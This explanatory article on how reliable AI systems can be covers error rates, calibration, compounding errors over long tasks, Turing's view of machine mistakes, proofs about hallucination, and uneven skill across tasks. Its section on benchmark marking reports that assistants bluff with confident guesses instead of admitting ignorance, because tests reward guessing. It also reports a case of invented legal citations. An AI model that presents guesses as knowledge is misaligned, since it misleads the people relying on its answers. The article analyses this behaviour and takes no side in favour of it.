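# Why machine intelligence is not expected to be perfect, and how reliable it should be

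## What it means for a machine to be reliable

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human judgement, such as answering questions, recognising faces, driving cars or writing software. Most current systems learn their behaviour from large collections of examples rather than following rules written by programmers. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text to predict which words come next, and is then trained further to act as an assistant. AI systems now outperform people at some tasks but still make mistakes, sometimes on questions that look easy. Anyone who wants to rely on one has to decide which mistakes are acceptable and how often.

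In everyday speech, something is reliable if it does what it should whenever someone needs it. Engineers measure reliability by counting failures. The count depends on several choices, and a single percentage doesn't show most of them.

### Error rates and their denominators

An error rate is the share of attempts in which a system gives a wrong result or, for a machine that runs continuously, the number of failures per hour or per mile. The choice of what to count failures against can change which system looks more reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two error rates for the same answers: the share of individual claims that were incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. The model o3 got 12.7% of claims wrong and made a major error in 22.0% of responses, compared with 12.9% and 20.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore did slightly worse than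 o3 by claim but slightly better by response. The rate per claim is more relevant to someone looking up a single fact, while someone forwarding the entire answer to a client needs the rate per response.

Machines that move raise the same problem. Suppose a delivery robot and a car each break down once every 100 hours. The robot travels at 5 kilometres an hour and the car at 100, so the robot breaks down every 500 kilometres and the car every 10,000. The car is twenty times as reliable per kilometre, even though the two are equally reliable per hour.

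Some denominators are also less certain than others. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, took the American figure of about one traffic death per 100 million miles, assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, and arrived at one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. A reader objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. They make many small decisions, and can correct most of the bad ones later. This is a good objection, because deaths and miles come from records, but the 100 decisions are a guess. Doubling that guess would make drivers look twice as reliable even though the number of deaths stayed the same.

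### Average cases and worst cases

Average-case reliability is how often a system succeeds on the inputs it usually receives. Worst-case reliability is how well it performs on the hardest inputs, including those an opponent has chosen. A front-door lock that turns smoothly for its owner every day has excellent average-case reliability, but the owner can't tell from that whether a burglar could pick it.

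Most published scores for AI systems are averages over a fixed set of test questions, known as a benchmark. *Humans are very reliable agents* blames this habit for much misplaced confidence. The best programs get about 99.9% right on a standard test of recognising handwritten digits. The test has only 10,000 images, a few of them ambiguous, so it can't measure error rates much below 0.1%. Accuracy of 99.9% may be as good as perfect for sorting post, but it is nowhere near that for operating heavy machinery. The essay uses "worst-case" loosely, because a rate of deaths per mile is still an average over easy and hard miles, though a very small one. In the stricter sense, worst-case performance is performance on the inputs a system handles worst. A system that is right on 99 kinds of input and always wrong on the hundredth averages 99% if all kinds are equally common, but scores 0% against an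 opponent who has found the hundredth.

An average also doesn't show whether failures follow a pattern. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a database. A manager can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it gets wrong, but has to doubt every result from the second. Running each task once will not show the difference, so the researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions.

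A system's average performance can stop being a good guide even when nobody is trying to make it fail. A person who learned to drive in a warm, dry city may have a spotless record and still slide off the road on the first icy morning in the mountains. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets in use. For software, the change can be so small that a person would hardly notice it, such as a database that returns its columns in a different order, or a customer who writes "end my plan" where others write "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones.

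### Calibration and abstention

A system that is sometimes wrong is much easier to use if it also indicates when its answers are likely to be wrong. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain on a hundred different days is well calibrated if it rains on about eighty of them, and the twenty or so dry days are not mistakes in the forecast. Researchers test AI systems in the same way. They group a system's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right.

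A system that attaches 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separately whether a system is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

Where confidence does carry information, a system can act on it by abstention, which means declining to answer or act when the chance of error is too high. A pharmacist who can't read a handwritten prescription telephones the doctor and does not guess at the dose. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

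| Outcome | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini ranks ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. The more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini still got about 54% of the questions it attempted wrong, compared with about 76% for o4-mini. Abstaining also leaves questions for somebody else to deal with, and a system that declined every question would be useless even though it never made an error.

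### Chains of steps

Much of the work that people want from AI takes many steps, and small error rates compound quickly. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any single error ruins the whole task, the chance of completing *n* steps successfully is *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires about 99.9% reliability per step.

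| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single questions, but it lets a machine complete tasks ten times as long.

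Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, restated the rule for tasks that have no obvious steps, measuring a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of that time, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so a 50% chance on a one-day task becomes 25% on a two-day task. Under the same assumption, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length would reach 80% reliability only on tasks about a third as long, 99% at about a seventieth of the length, and 99.9% at about a seven-hundredth.

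All of this assumes that steps fail independently. If they don't, a long chain can be more or less reliable than the formula predicts. It is more reliable when failures are concentrated in the same runs. For example, if one copy of a program in every hundred gets every step wrong and the others get every step right, each step succeeds 99% of the time on average, and so does a chain of 100 steps.

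Errors are more dangerous when they lead to further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but by the 15th turn even the best model in that experiment got the whole chain right less than half the time. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more often a model erred at the hundredth turn, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that work through a problem in writing before each answer ("thinking" models) did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, so the weakness belongs to certain models and not to machines in general.

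Researchers have not settled whether real agents fail at a constant rate, as Ord proposed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that the tasks agents could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. With a constant failure rate, they would be about three times shorter. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a newer analysis in which the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. He called the lengths of task that agents can manage at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

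But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks allow 99% success per step and the other half 80%. Average success is then about 51% at 10 steps and 41% at 20, far above the 26% that squaring would give, even though every task follows the squaring rule exactly. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point and concludes that curves of success against task length cannot show a falling risk. Repeated runs of the same tasks did not show one either. For five of the strongest models in one of METR's data releases, they pointed towards a rising risk, though under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. The simple formula is best treated as a baseline.

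Small errors need not ruin a long task if someone, or something, corrects them along the way. A typist who hits a wrong key once in a hundred strokes can still hand in a clean page, because they correct most slips right away. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds correction into every step. It puts the same small question to a language model repeatedly until one answer leads all others by a set number of votes. If the model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the paper's formula implies that a lead of two votes cuts the error rate per step to about one in 10,000. A chain of 100 steps then succeeds about 99% of the time, compared with 37% without voting.

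They tried the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a small, inexpensive model completed all of them without an error. The puzzle suits the method unusually well, since each move has one right answer and the researchers supplied the winning strategy. Voting also does not help if the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Meyerson and colleagues had to discard overlong and badly formatted replies because these tended to go wrong together, and even with those replies removed, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

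### From error rate to harm

The harm a system does depends on how often it fails, how bad each failure is and how many times people use it, so even a trustworthy error rate can't by itself show whether the system is reliable enough. An infusion pump that gave a lethal dose once in a million uses would have an error rate of 0.0001%, but at 50 million uses a year it would kill 50 patients a year. A spelling checker that was wrong once in a hundred words would fail 10,000 times as often, but most of its errors would waste only a few seconds.

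Even a respectable accuracy rate can look alarming when a system is used often enough. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi, an AI start-up, checked the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. Across 4,326 searches, Oumi found 85% of the answers correct with one version of Google's model and 91% with the next. Google replied that the study had "serious holes". Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and from this The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) cautions that this total is less reliable than the percentage. It applies the error rate to all searches, as if each one produced an AI answer. It also counts a wrong release date for a film the same as a wrong dose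 of a medicine.

Rabanser and colleagues account for severity by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average seriousness of the breach. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score, because good behaviour 99% of the time would otherwise hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They also think that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

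People can agree on all these measurements and still disagree about how reliable an AI should be. By the human standard, an AI is reliable enough if it does at least as well as the people who would otherwise do the task. By the machine standard, it should meet its makers' specifications as dependably as other tools and products meet theirs. By the engineering standard, the tolerated failure rate should depend on how much harm a failure does, and the developer should show that the system meets that rate before anyone uses it.

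## The argument that any system that learns will sometimes be wrong

None of the three standards requires a machine that never fails, partly because a system that learns from examples, or guesses when it can't be certain, will sometimes be wrong even when every part of it works perfectly. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, made this argument in the 1940s, when there were only a handful of electronic computers. In the past few years, theorists have turned part of it into a theorem about language models that gives a rate at which some of them must produce falsehoods.

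### Turing on mistakes

In February 1947, in the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence, Turing argued that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The text is in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of his writings. In 1948 he wrote in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory that he never published, that not making mistakes "is not a requirement for intelligence".

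Two years later, Turing (1950) explained himself more fully in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He attributed the common claim that machines cannot make mistakes to a confusion between two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended, as when a calculator with a cracked circuit shows 5 for 2 + 2. An error of conclusion is a false output from a machine that is working as designed, as when a navigation program follows its map correctly and sends a driver to a bridge that collapsed last month.

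Good parts and careful assembly can make a computer's errors of functioning very rare, but they do not prevent errors of conclusion. When a language model gives the wrong date for a battle, the chips have normally done every multiplication correctly. People who say that computers are never wrong are usually thinking of errors of functioning.

Turing wrote that when a machine reasons by induction, drawing general conclusions from particular cases, the method must be expected "to lead occasionally to erroneous results". Elsewhere in the paper he gave the example of English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The belief that everybody speaks English fits everyone they have met. Meeting a French family would correct it, but however many cases a learner has seen, the next could be an exception.

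Near the end of the paper he also argued that a process a machine has learned can't give "a hundred per cent certainty of result", because then the machine could not unlearn it. This argument is weaker, because being able to change a behaviour later doesn't make it wrong now. A child who has learned to multiply could perhaps unlearn it, and might still get every sum right in the meantime.

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk given on a BBC radio discussion programme, connected mistakes with originality. Turing said that people can rely on an ordinary machine unless it breaks down, while a mathematician makes a certain proportion of mistakes. He thought the risk of mistakes was "an unavoidable corollary" of the mathematician's power to find entirely new methods, and added that the most reliable people seldom find any. This observation about people applies better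 to the search for an idea than to the finished work. A mathematician can guess freely in a notebook and publish only what survives checking, sometimes by a program that verifies every line of the proof.

Turing thought there was a limit to how much error was acceptable. In the same talk he imagined a machine that produces every possible statement. It would eventually produce every true one, but about half of its output would be false, so its verdicts would be "quite worthless". The machines he predicted would produce true statements much more often than that. He also thought a machine would give itself away if it kept making the same sort of mistake and could not correct itself or learn from someone else's argument.

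### Questions that no machine can always answer

Turing had a mathematical reason for linking intelligence with error. In 1936 he proved that no computer can solve certain clearly stated problems, even with unlimited time and memory. So a machine that is asked every question of a certain kind will get some of them wrong or never answer them.

A riddle roughly illustrates the proof. Suppose you ask a friend, "Will your answer to this question be no?", and insist on a yes or a no. If she says yes, she is wrong because her answer was yes, and if she says no, she is wrong because her answer was no. She can avoid a mistake only by refusing to answer.

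The same trap works on computers. Suppose that somebody writes a program called Oracle to answer questions of the form "If program P receives its own text as input, will it ever answer yes?" A rival can defeat it in three steps:

1. The rival writes a short program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and puts that question about P to Oracle.
2. Contrary then gives the opposite answer. It answers no if Oracle answered yes, and yes if Oracle answered no. If Oracle never replies, Contrary waits for ever.
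3. The rival asks Oracle what Contrary will do when it receives its own text.

If Oracle answers yes or no, Contrary gives the opposite answer, so Oracle was wrong. If Oracle never replies, Contrary never answers yes, so the correct reply was no and Oracle failed to give it. A better Oracle doesn't solve the problem, because the rival can write a new Contrary for it.

Some people took results like this one as proof that human minds can do what machines can't. They argued that a machine that sorts provable formulas from unprovable ones must sometimes fail to answer, while a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and should eventually reach a decision. In his 1947 lecture, Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, which could be built to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. He said mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and their colleagues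 overlook the blunders and give them another chance. In 1950 he added that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to feel superior when a machine does.

The theorem has little bearing on how often an everyday AI system will fail. A program that reads X-rays doesn't have to predict the behaviour of other programs, let alone of one written to contradict it. The theorem applies more directly to tools that inspect software. A checker that has to decide, for every possible program, whether it can crash must miss some crashes, raise some false alarms or leave some programs undecided. Programmers use such checkers anyway, because only some of the programs they write cause these problems.

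The theorem shows that no machine can answer every question of this kind and always be right. A machine can still avoid errors by answering only when it has found a proof.

### Why true training text still leads to false output

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that false statements in the training data can't fully explain hallucinations. Under certain conditions, a model trained on only true statements would still produce false ones, at a predictable rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which they wrote with two colleagues, extends the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

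The proofs apply to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. The resulting model, before any further training as an assistant, is called a base model.

The proofs also depend on the kind of fact. Some facts follow from a rule. Anyone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two compared. Other facts are arbitrary. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that has never come across it can only guess. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

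The OpenAI proof works by turning a question about writing into a question about judging. Imagine an exam in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training text and half are false statements picked at random. The candidate has to say which are valid. Any base model can sit this exam, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might produce. The examiner counts a statement as "valid" in the model's judgement if its probability is above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible false statements. A model that does badly in this exam must also write many falsehoods:

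*e* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

- *e* is the share of the model's output that is false.
- *m* is the share of the exam that it gets wrong.
- *V* is the number of possible valid statements, and *E* the number of possible false ones.
- *δ* (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

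The factor of two comes from the design of the exam. Suppose the true statements that the model puts below the threshold make up 40% of the training text. Half of the exam consists of true statements, so the model loses 20% of its marks on them. If the model is well calibrated, about 40% of its own output also consists of statements below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because there are only *V* true statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/*E*. Nearly all of the 40% is therefore false, which is twice the 20% lost in the exam. The factor of two also holds for falsehoods above the threshold, because each makes up 1/(2*E*) of the exam but more than 1/*E* of the model's output.

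The bound can be very close to the real error rate. Suppose a model has to state the birthdays of 1,000 people, ignoring leap years, and has learned nothing about any of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. If the model spreads its probability evenly, every statement falls just below the threshold, so it rejects them all and gets the true half of the exam wrong. That makes *m* one half and *δ* zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The real error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

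### Facts that appear only once

A real model has learned some birthdays and missed others. To estimate how many it has missed, Kalai and Vempala borrowed a method that Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the method estimates a 20 in 100 chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. When many species have been seen only once, there are probably many more that haven't been seen yet.

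Birthdays work the same way. Suppose that 20% of the training examples are the only mention of somebody's birthday. Then about 20% of new examples from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can memorise birthdays mentioned once, so the errors come from the people whose birthdays are never mentioned. A base model imitates its training text, so it gives dates for these people about as often as the text would, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

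The OpenAI paper states the bound for arbitrary facts like this:

*e* ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them that answer a question no other example answers. *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364, and ln is the natural logarithm. The error rate *e* and the miscalibration *δ* are as before. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

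The researchers also describe a perfectly calibrated model that does almost as well as the bound permits. It memorises every answer in its training data and picks at random when it has to answer anything else. With *s* at 20% and no miscalibration, the two formulas give these results:

| Training examples | Facts mentioned only once | Error rate can't be below | The memorising model's error rate is at most |
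|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200,000 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The table suggests that this approximation is good for very large collections of text but poor for small ones.

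The rate also varies greatly with the subject. Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of these posts describe a lunch that nobody mentions again, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it writes about. Titles of published articles, by contrast, appear in reference lists, on their authors' web pages and in several indexes. There is therefore hardly any statistical pressure to invent them, yet models became notorious for doing so.

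Those inventions must have other causes, such as the model being too small to store everything it has read. Some causes disappear when the model improves. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models take in text in chunks that may be several letters long, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a "thinking" model, spelled the word out and found the one D. Other causes would remain however much the model improved. No model can be expected to decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, so its only correct reply is that it doesn't know.

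### Marking that rewards a guess

Further training after the first stage reduces hallucinations, and assistants can learn to say "I don't know". The OpenAI paper argues that assistants still bluff because of the tests developers compete on, most of which award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A blind guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Guessing scores better on average, however small the chance of being right, as students know from multiple-choice exams.

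The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, marks replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its marking instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer. Language models mark several of these tests and sometimes accept wrong answers, which gives bluffing another advantage.

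The paper proposes a system of penalties, like those some school and university entrance exams have used. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* might be 75%. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect an average score of

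*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering improves a model's expected score only when the model is confident enough. A 50% threshold requires a penalty of one point, and a 90% threshold requires nine. A 75% threshold requires three, although the paper mistakenly prints two.

Penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, o4-mini scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini when only right answers counted. If each wrong answer had cost a point, o4-mini would have scored −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Neither model was working under that rule, so we can't tell from these scores how either would have behaved under it.

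The arithmetic is correct, and developers who want high scores would probably end up with models that guess. But the paper doesn't establish how much hallucination the marking causes. It combines theory with a survey of tests, and doesn't train the same model under two marking schemes and compare the results. It includes OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before later training and less closely afterward. This is consistent with the paper's explanation, but later training changes many things about a model besides how often it guesses.

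Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations but doesn't change the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

### Limits of the argument

Kalai and Vempala warn that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", and the OpenAI paper describes a program that never hallucinates. The program answers questions from a fixed list, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bounds don't apply to it because it isn't designed to imitate the range of ordinary language.

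A system that abstains when it is unsure answers fewer questions. For birthdays, that may be worthwhile. A program that kept a list of the birthdays it had seen could answer the 80% of questions about people on the list and avoid every error by declining the other 20%. A system that generalises from examples has no such list to check. The English child who thinks that everybody speaks English has nothing to show her that she is about to be wrong. Abstention works only as well as a system can recognise its own ignorance, and this ability is still imperfect, as the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA showed. People also mostly want AI for cases that its training examples didn't include. The OpenAI paper cites proofs by other theorists that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce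 the full range of valid ones.

The bounds also depend on calibration, and only base models have a strong reason to be calibrated. If a base model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, and training usually makes such improvements. The assistants people use have been trained further with other goals, and a miscalibration of 20 percentage points would be enough to cancel the 20% floor for birthdays. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for a finished assistant, though it helps explain why developers have to work so hard to remove errors that come from pretraining.

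Another difficulty is the definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to Kalai and Vempala's work, points out that a "fact" in their framework is any statement that the source of the training documents might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't include, even if it is true, and an error that Wikipedia does include counts as a fact. This definition matches the ordinary meaning of truth only if the source is accurate and complete. Assuming accuracy doesn't weaken the argument, because mistakes in the training text would tend to make a model's output worse. Assuming completeness matters more for anyone who hopes that AI will discover something new, since a new truth would count as a hallucination.

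*Innovation* also uses a very strict test, under which a model hallucinates if it gives any probability to a false statement. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that a model fails this test if it gives every possible string of words some chance of appearing, as language models commonly do. Such a model could still produce only one falsehood in a trillion statements. The rate of falsehoods is what matters to a user, and a proof that the rate can't be zero doesn't justify any particular rate above zero.

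The difference matters when a developer has to account for a failure. Kalai and Vempala mention a case in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited invented court cases. Published decisions, like journal articles, usually appear in many documents, so by the theorem's reasoning there was little statistical need for a model to invent any. The model also could have looked up each case in a database before citing it, instead of relying on memory.

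## The argument that skill in one domain does not carry over to others

The errors that Kalai and Vempala analysed come from missing information, as when a model guesses a birthday it has never seen. A learner can also make mistakes because it is good at something. Turing gave an example in *Intelligent Machinery*, based on a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. Gauss's teacher asked him to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, and he immediately wrote down 483. He had presumably noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps. The total of such a series is the number of terms times the average of the first and the last, here 14 × 34.5.

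Turing then imagined a class that has to do several sums like this. In the first five, the numbers rise in equal steps. The sixth is 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199, where the ninth number is 112 instead of the 111 that would fit the pattern. If Gauss doesn't notice, his shortcut gives 1,887 instead of 1,888. Turing thought the less intelligent children would be unlikely to make this mistake. They would add the numbers one by one, so the break in the pattern wouldn't affect their answer.

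Gauss would still beat those children on most sums. He gets this one wrong because of the habit that makes him fast on the others.

### How training produces uneven skill

Machine learning can produce Gauss's kind of mistake in four steps:

1. Developers choose a set of training cases and a way of scoring the results.
2. The training procedure adjusts the system in whatever way raises its score on those cases.
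3. Several methods may score equally well. On the first five sums, Gauss's shortcut and patient addition give identical answers, so the scores can't favour the more careful method.
4. On other kinds of case the methods give different answers, and nothing in training has corrected the wrong ones.

More varied training cases help. If one of the first five sums had contained an unusual term, Gauss would have lost a mark and might have started to check. But somebody has to think of the unusual case, or it has to turn up in the data by chance.

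Researchers call the resulting profile jagged, meaning that a system is very good at some tasks and poor at similar-looking ones. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied how it arises in a small game where he could calculate every right answer. Each board has four weights placed in five slots. The network, a small learning program, has to predict whether the next board will be light, medium or heavy. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. A heavy total turns a hidden switch on, a light total turns it off, and a medium total leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next board.

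Tsiokos trained networks on the predictions alone, then checked whether a simple classifier could read the five totals from their internal activity. The classifier read the slot 1 total correctly 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10%. Adding up the weights in slot 2 takes the same skill as adding up those in slot 1, but the networks learned to do it only for slot 1, because the other slots never affected their score.

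The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for a pass. But on some sequences of boards he constructed as a test, the predicted odds were as wrong as if the network had the switch in the opposite position. The networks also tended to misread boards whose slot 1 total was near the border between two categories.

Uneven learning of the totals explains only part of this, because some failures remained when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals. His networks were tiny, with a few dozen internal units, and he leaves it to future work to test whether larger systems behave the same way.

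### How new training can damage old skills

A network stores all its skills in one set of numbers, and training on a new task changes those numbers. Tsiokos took a network that calculated every total correctly and began to train it on the predictions as well. After a single training step, it got some totals wrong. When he stopped the new training from changing the part that did the adding, the network still got every total right.

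So a developer can't assume that a system still has a skill just because an earlier version had it. The remedy is to keep training the system on the old skill alongside the new one, and to retest the old skill after each round.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

People sometimes say the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that no system can be good at everything. Suppose, for example, that a secret rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of four playing cards, so there are 16 possible rules. A learner sees the answers for three cards and has to guess the fourth. Whatever the three answers were, exactly two of the 16 rules fit them, and one assigns "yes" to the fourth card while the other assigns "no". If all 16 rules are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time.

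A learner therefore has to assume that some rules are more likely than others, and an assumption that helps in some possible worlds will hurt in others. Gauss assumed that the sixth sum would be like the first five.

The theorems average over every possible rule, and most possible rules have no pattern, so they don't show that being good at chess makes a system worse at law. The tasks people care about have a great deal in common, since they involve the same languages, arithmetic and physical world. A learner could do better than others on all of those tasks and do worse only on patternless ones that nobody will ever give it. The theorems also apply to people, who can learn both chess and law.

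### Limited training effort

A more practical reason for uneven skill is that training has to stop at some point. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a fixed budget that the system's different capabilities share:

*W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *W*ₘ = *B*

*B* is the total amount of training, and each *W* is the part of it that affects one capability. Under the paper's assumptions, a capability improves by at least a constant times its *W*, apart from a small error term. If the training score depends mostly on predicting the next few words, most of the training will go to skills that help with this. Very little may go to long-term planning, because it hardly changes the score.

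With a fixed budget, more training for one capability lowers the improvement that the theorem guarantees for the others. Their actual performance can still rise, because the theorem guarantees only a minimum. Shu and Wei also point out that capabilities can share parts, so practice at algebra may help with physics. The trade-off is severe only where skills have little in common or interfere with each other.

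The paper is mainly theoretical, and its results depend on how one divides a system's abilities into separate capabilities, for which there is no agreed method. It does make predictions that developers could check, such as that how training effort is distributed early on should predict later unevenness better than model size does.

### A model of the gaps

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, starts from a system that has already finished training and asks what its unevenness means for users. He imagines all possible questions laid out along a line, with similar questions close together. The system knows the right answer at certain points on the line. Between two known points it has to estimate, and the best estimate lies on a straight line between the two known answers. The true answers wander randomly between those points, so the estimate is usually a little off.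 For a question at *x*, with the nearest known points at *a* and *b* on either side, the expected squared error is

*σ*²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*)

If the known points are at 0 and 8, a question at 1 has an expected squared error of 0.875, and a question in the middle, at 4, has an error of 2. If the known points are only 2 apart, the error in the middle is 0.5. Averaged over a whole gap, the error is one sixth of the gap's length.

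The main result is that users land in the long gaps disproportionately often. Gans compares the system to a bridge that alternates between 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing.

The same thing happens on the line of questions. If *λ* (lambda) is the number of known points per unit of length and the points are evenly spaced, the average error is 1/(6*λ*). Gans assumes that the points are scattered at random, which makes the average error 1/(3*λ*). The uneven spacing doubles the error, even though the system knows just as many answers. A benchmark that tested each gap equally often would not show this increase, because users' questions fall in long gaps more often than in short ones.

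Gans uses the model to explain why surprising failures persist as systems get larger. Doubling the number of supports under the bridge cuts the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but a walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. He concludes that growth reduces the errors without changing how uneven they are relative to one another.

This is correct, but less discouraging than it sounds. Suppose that a walker is safe on any span shorter than 6 metres. Before the doubling, 80% of the bridge is unsafe. Afterwards, all of it is safe, although it is exactly as uneven as before. The result is similar when the gaps are random. If users can tolerate gaps up to three times the original average, Gans's formulas imply that about 20% of questions initially fall in longer gaps, and that doubling the number of known points reduces this to less than 2%.

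The result also depends on new knowledge arriving at random. Developers who looked for the longest gaps and filled those first would make the system more even as well as more accurate. On the other hand, the basic model leaves out regions that training systematically misses, like the unused slots in Tsiokos's game, which more of the same training data wouldn't fill.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

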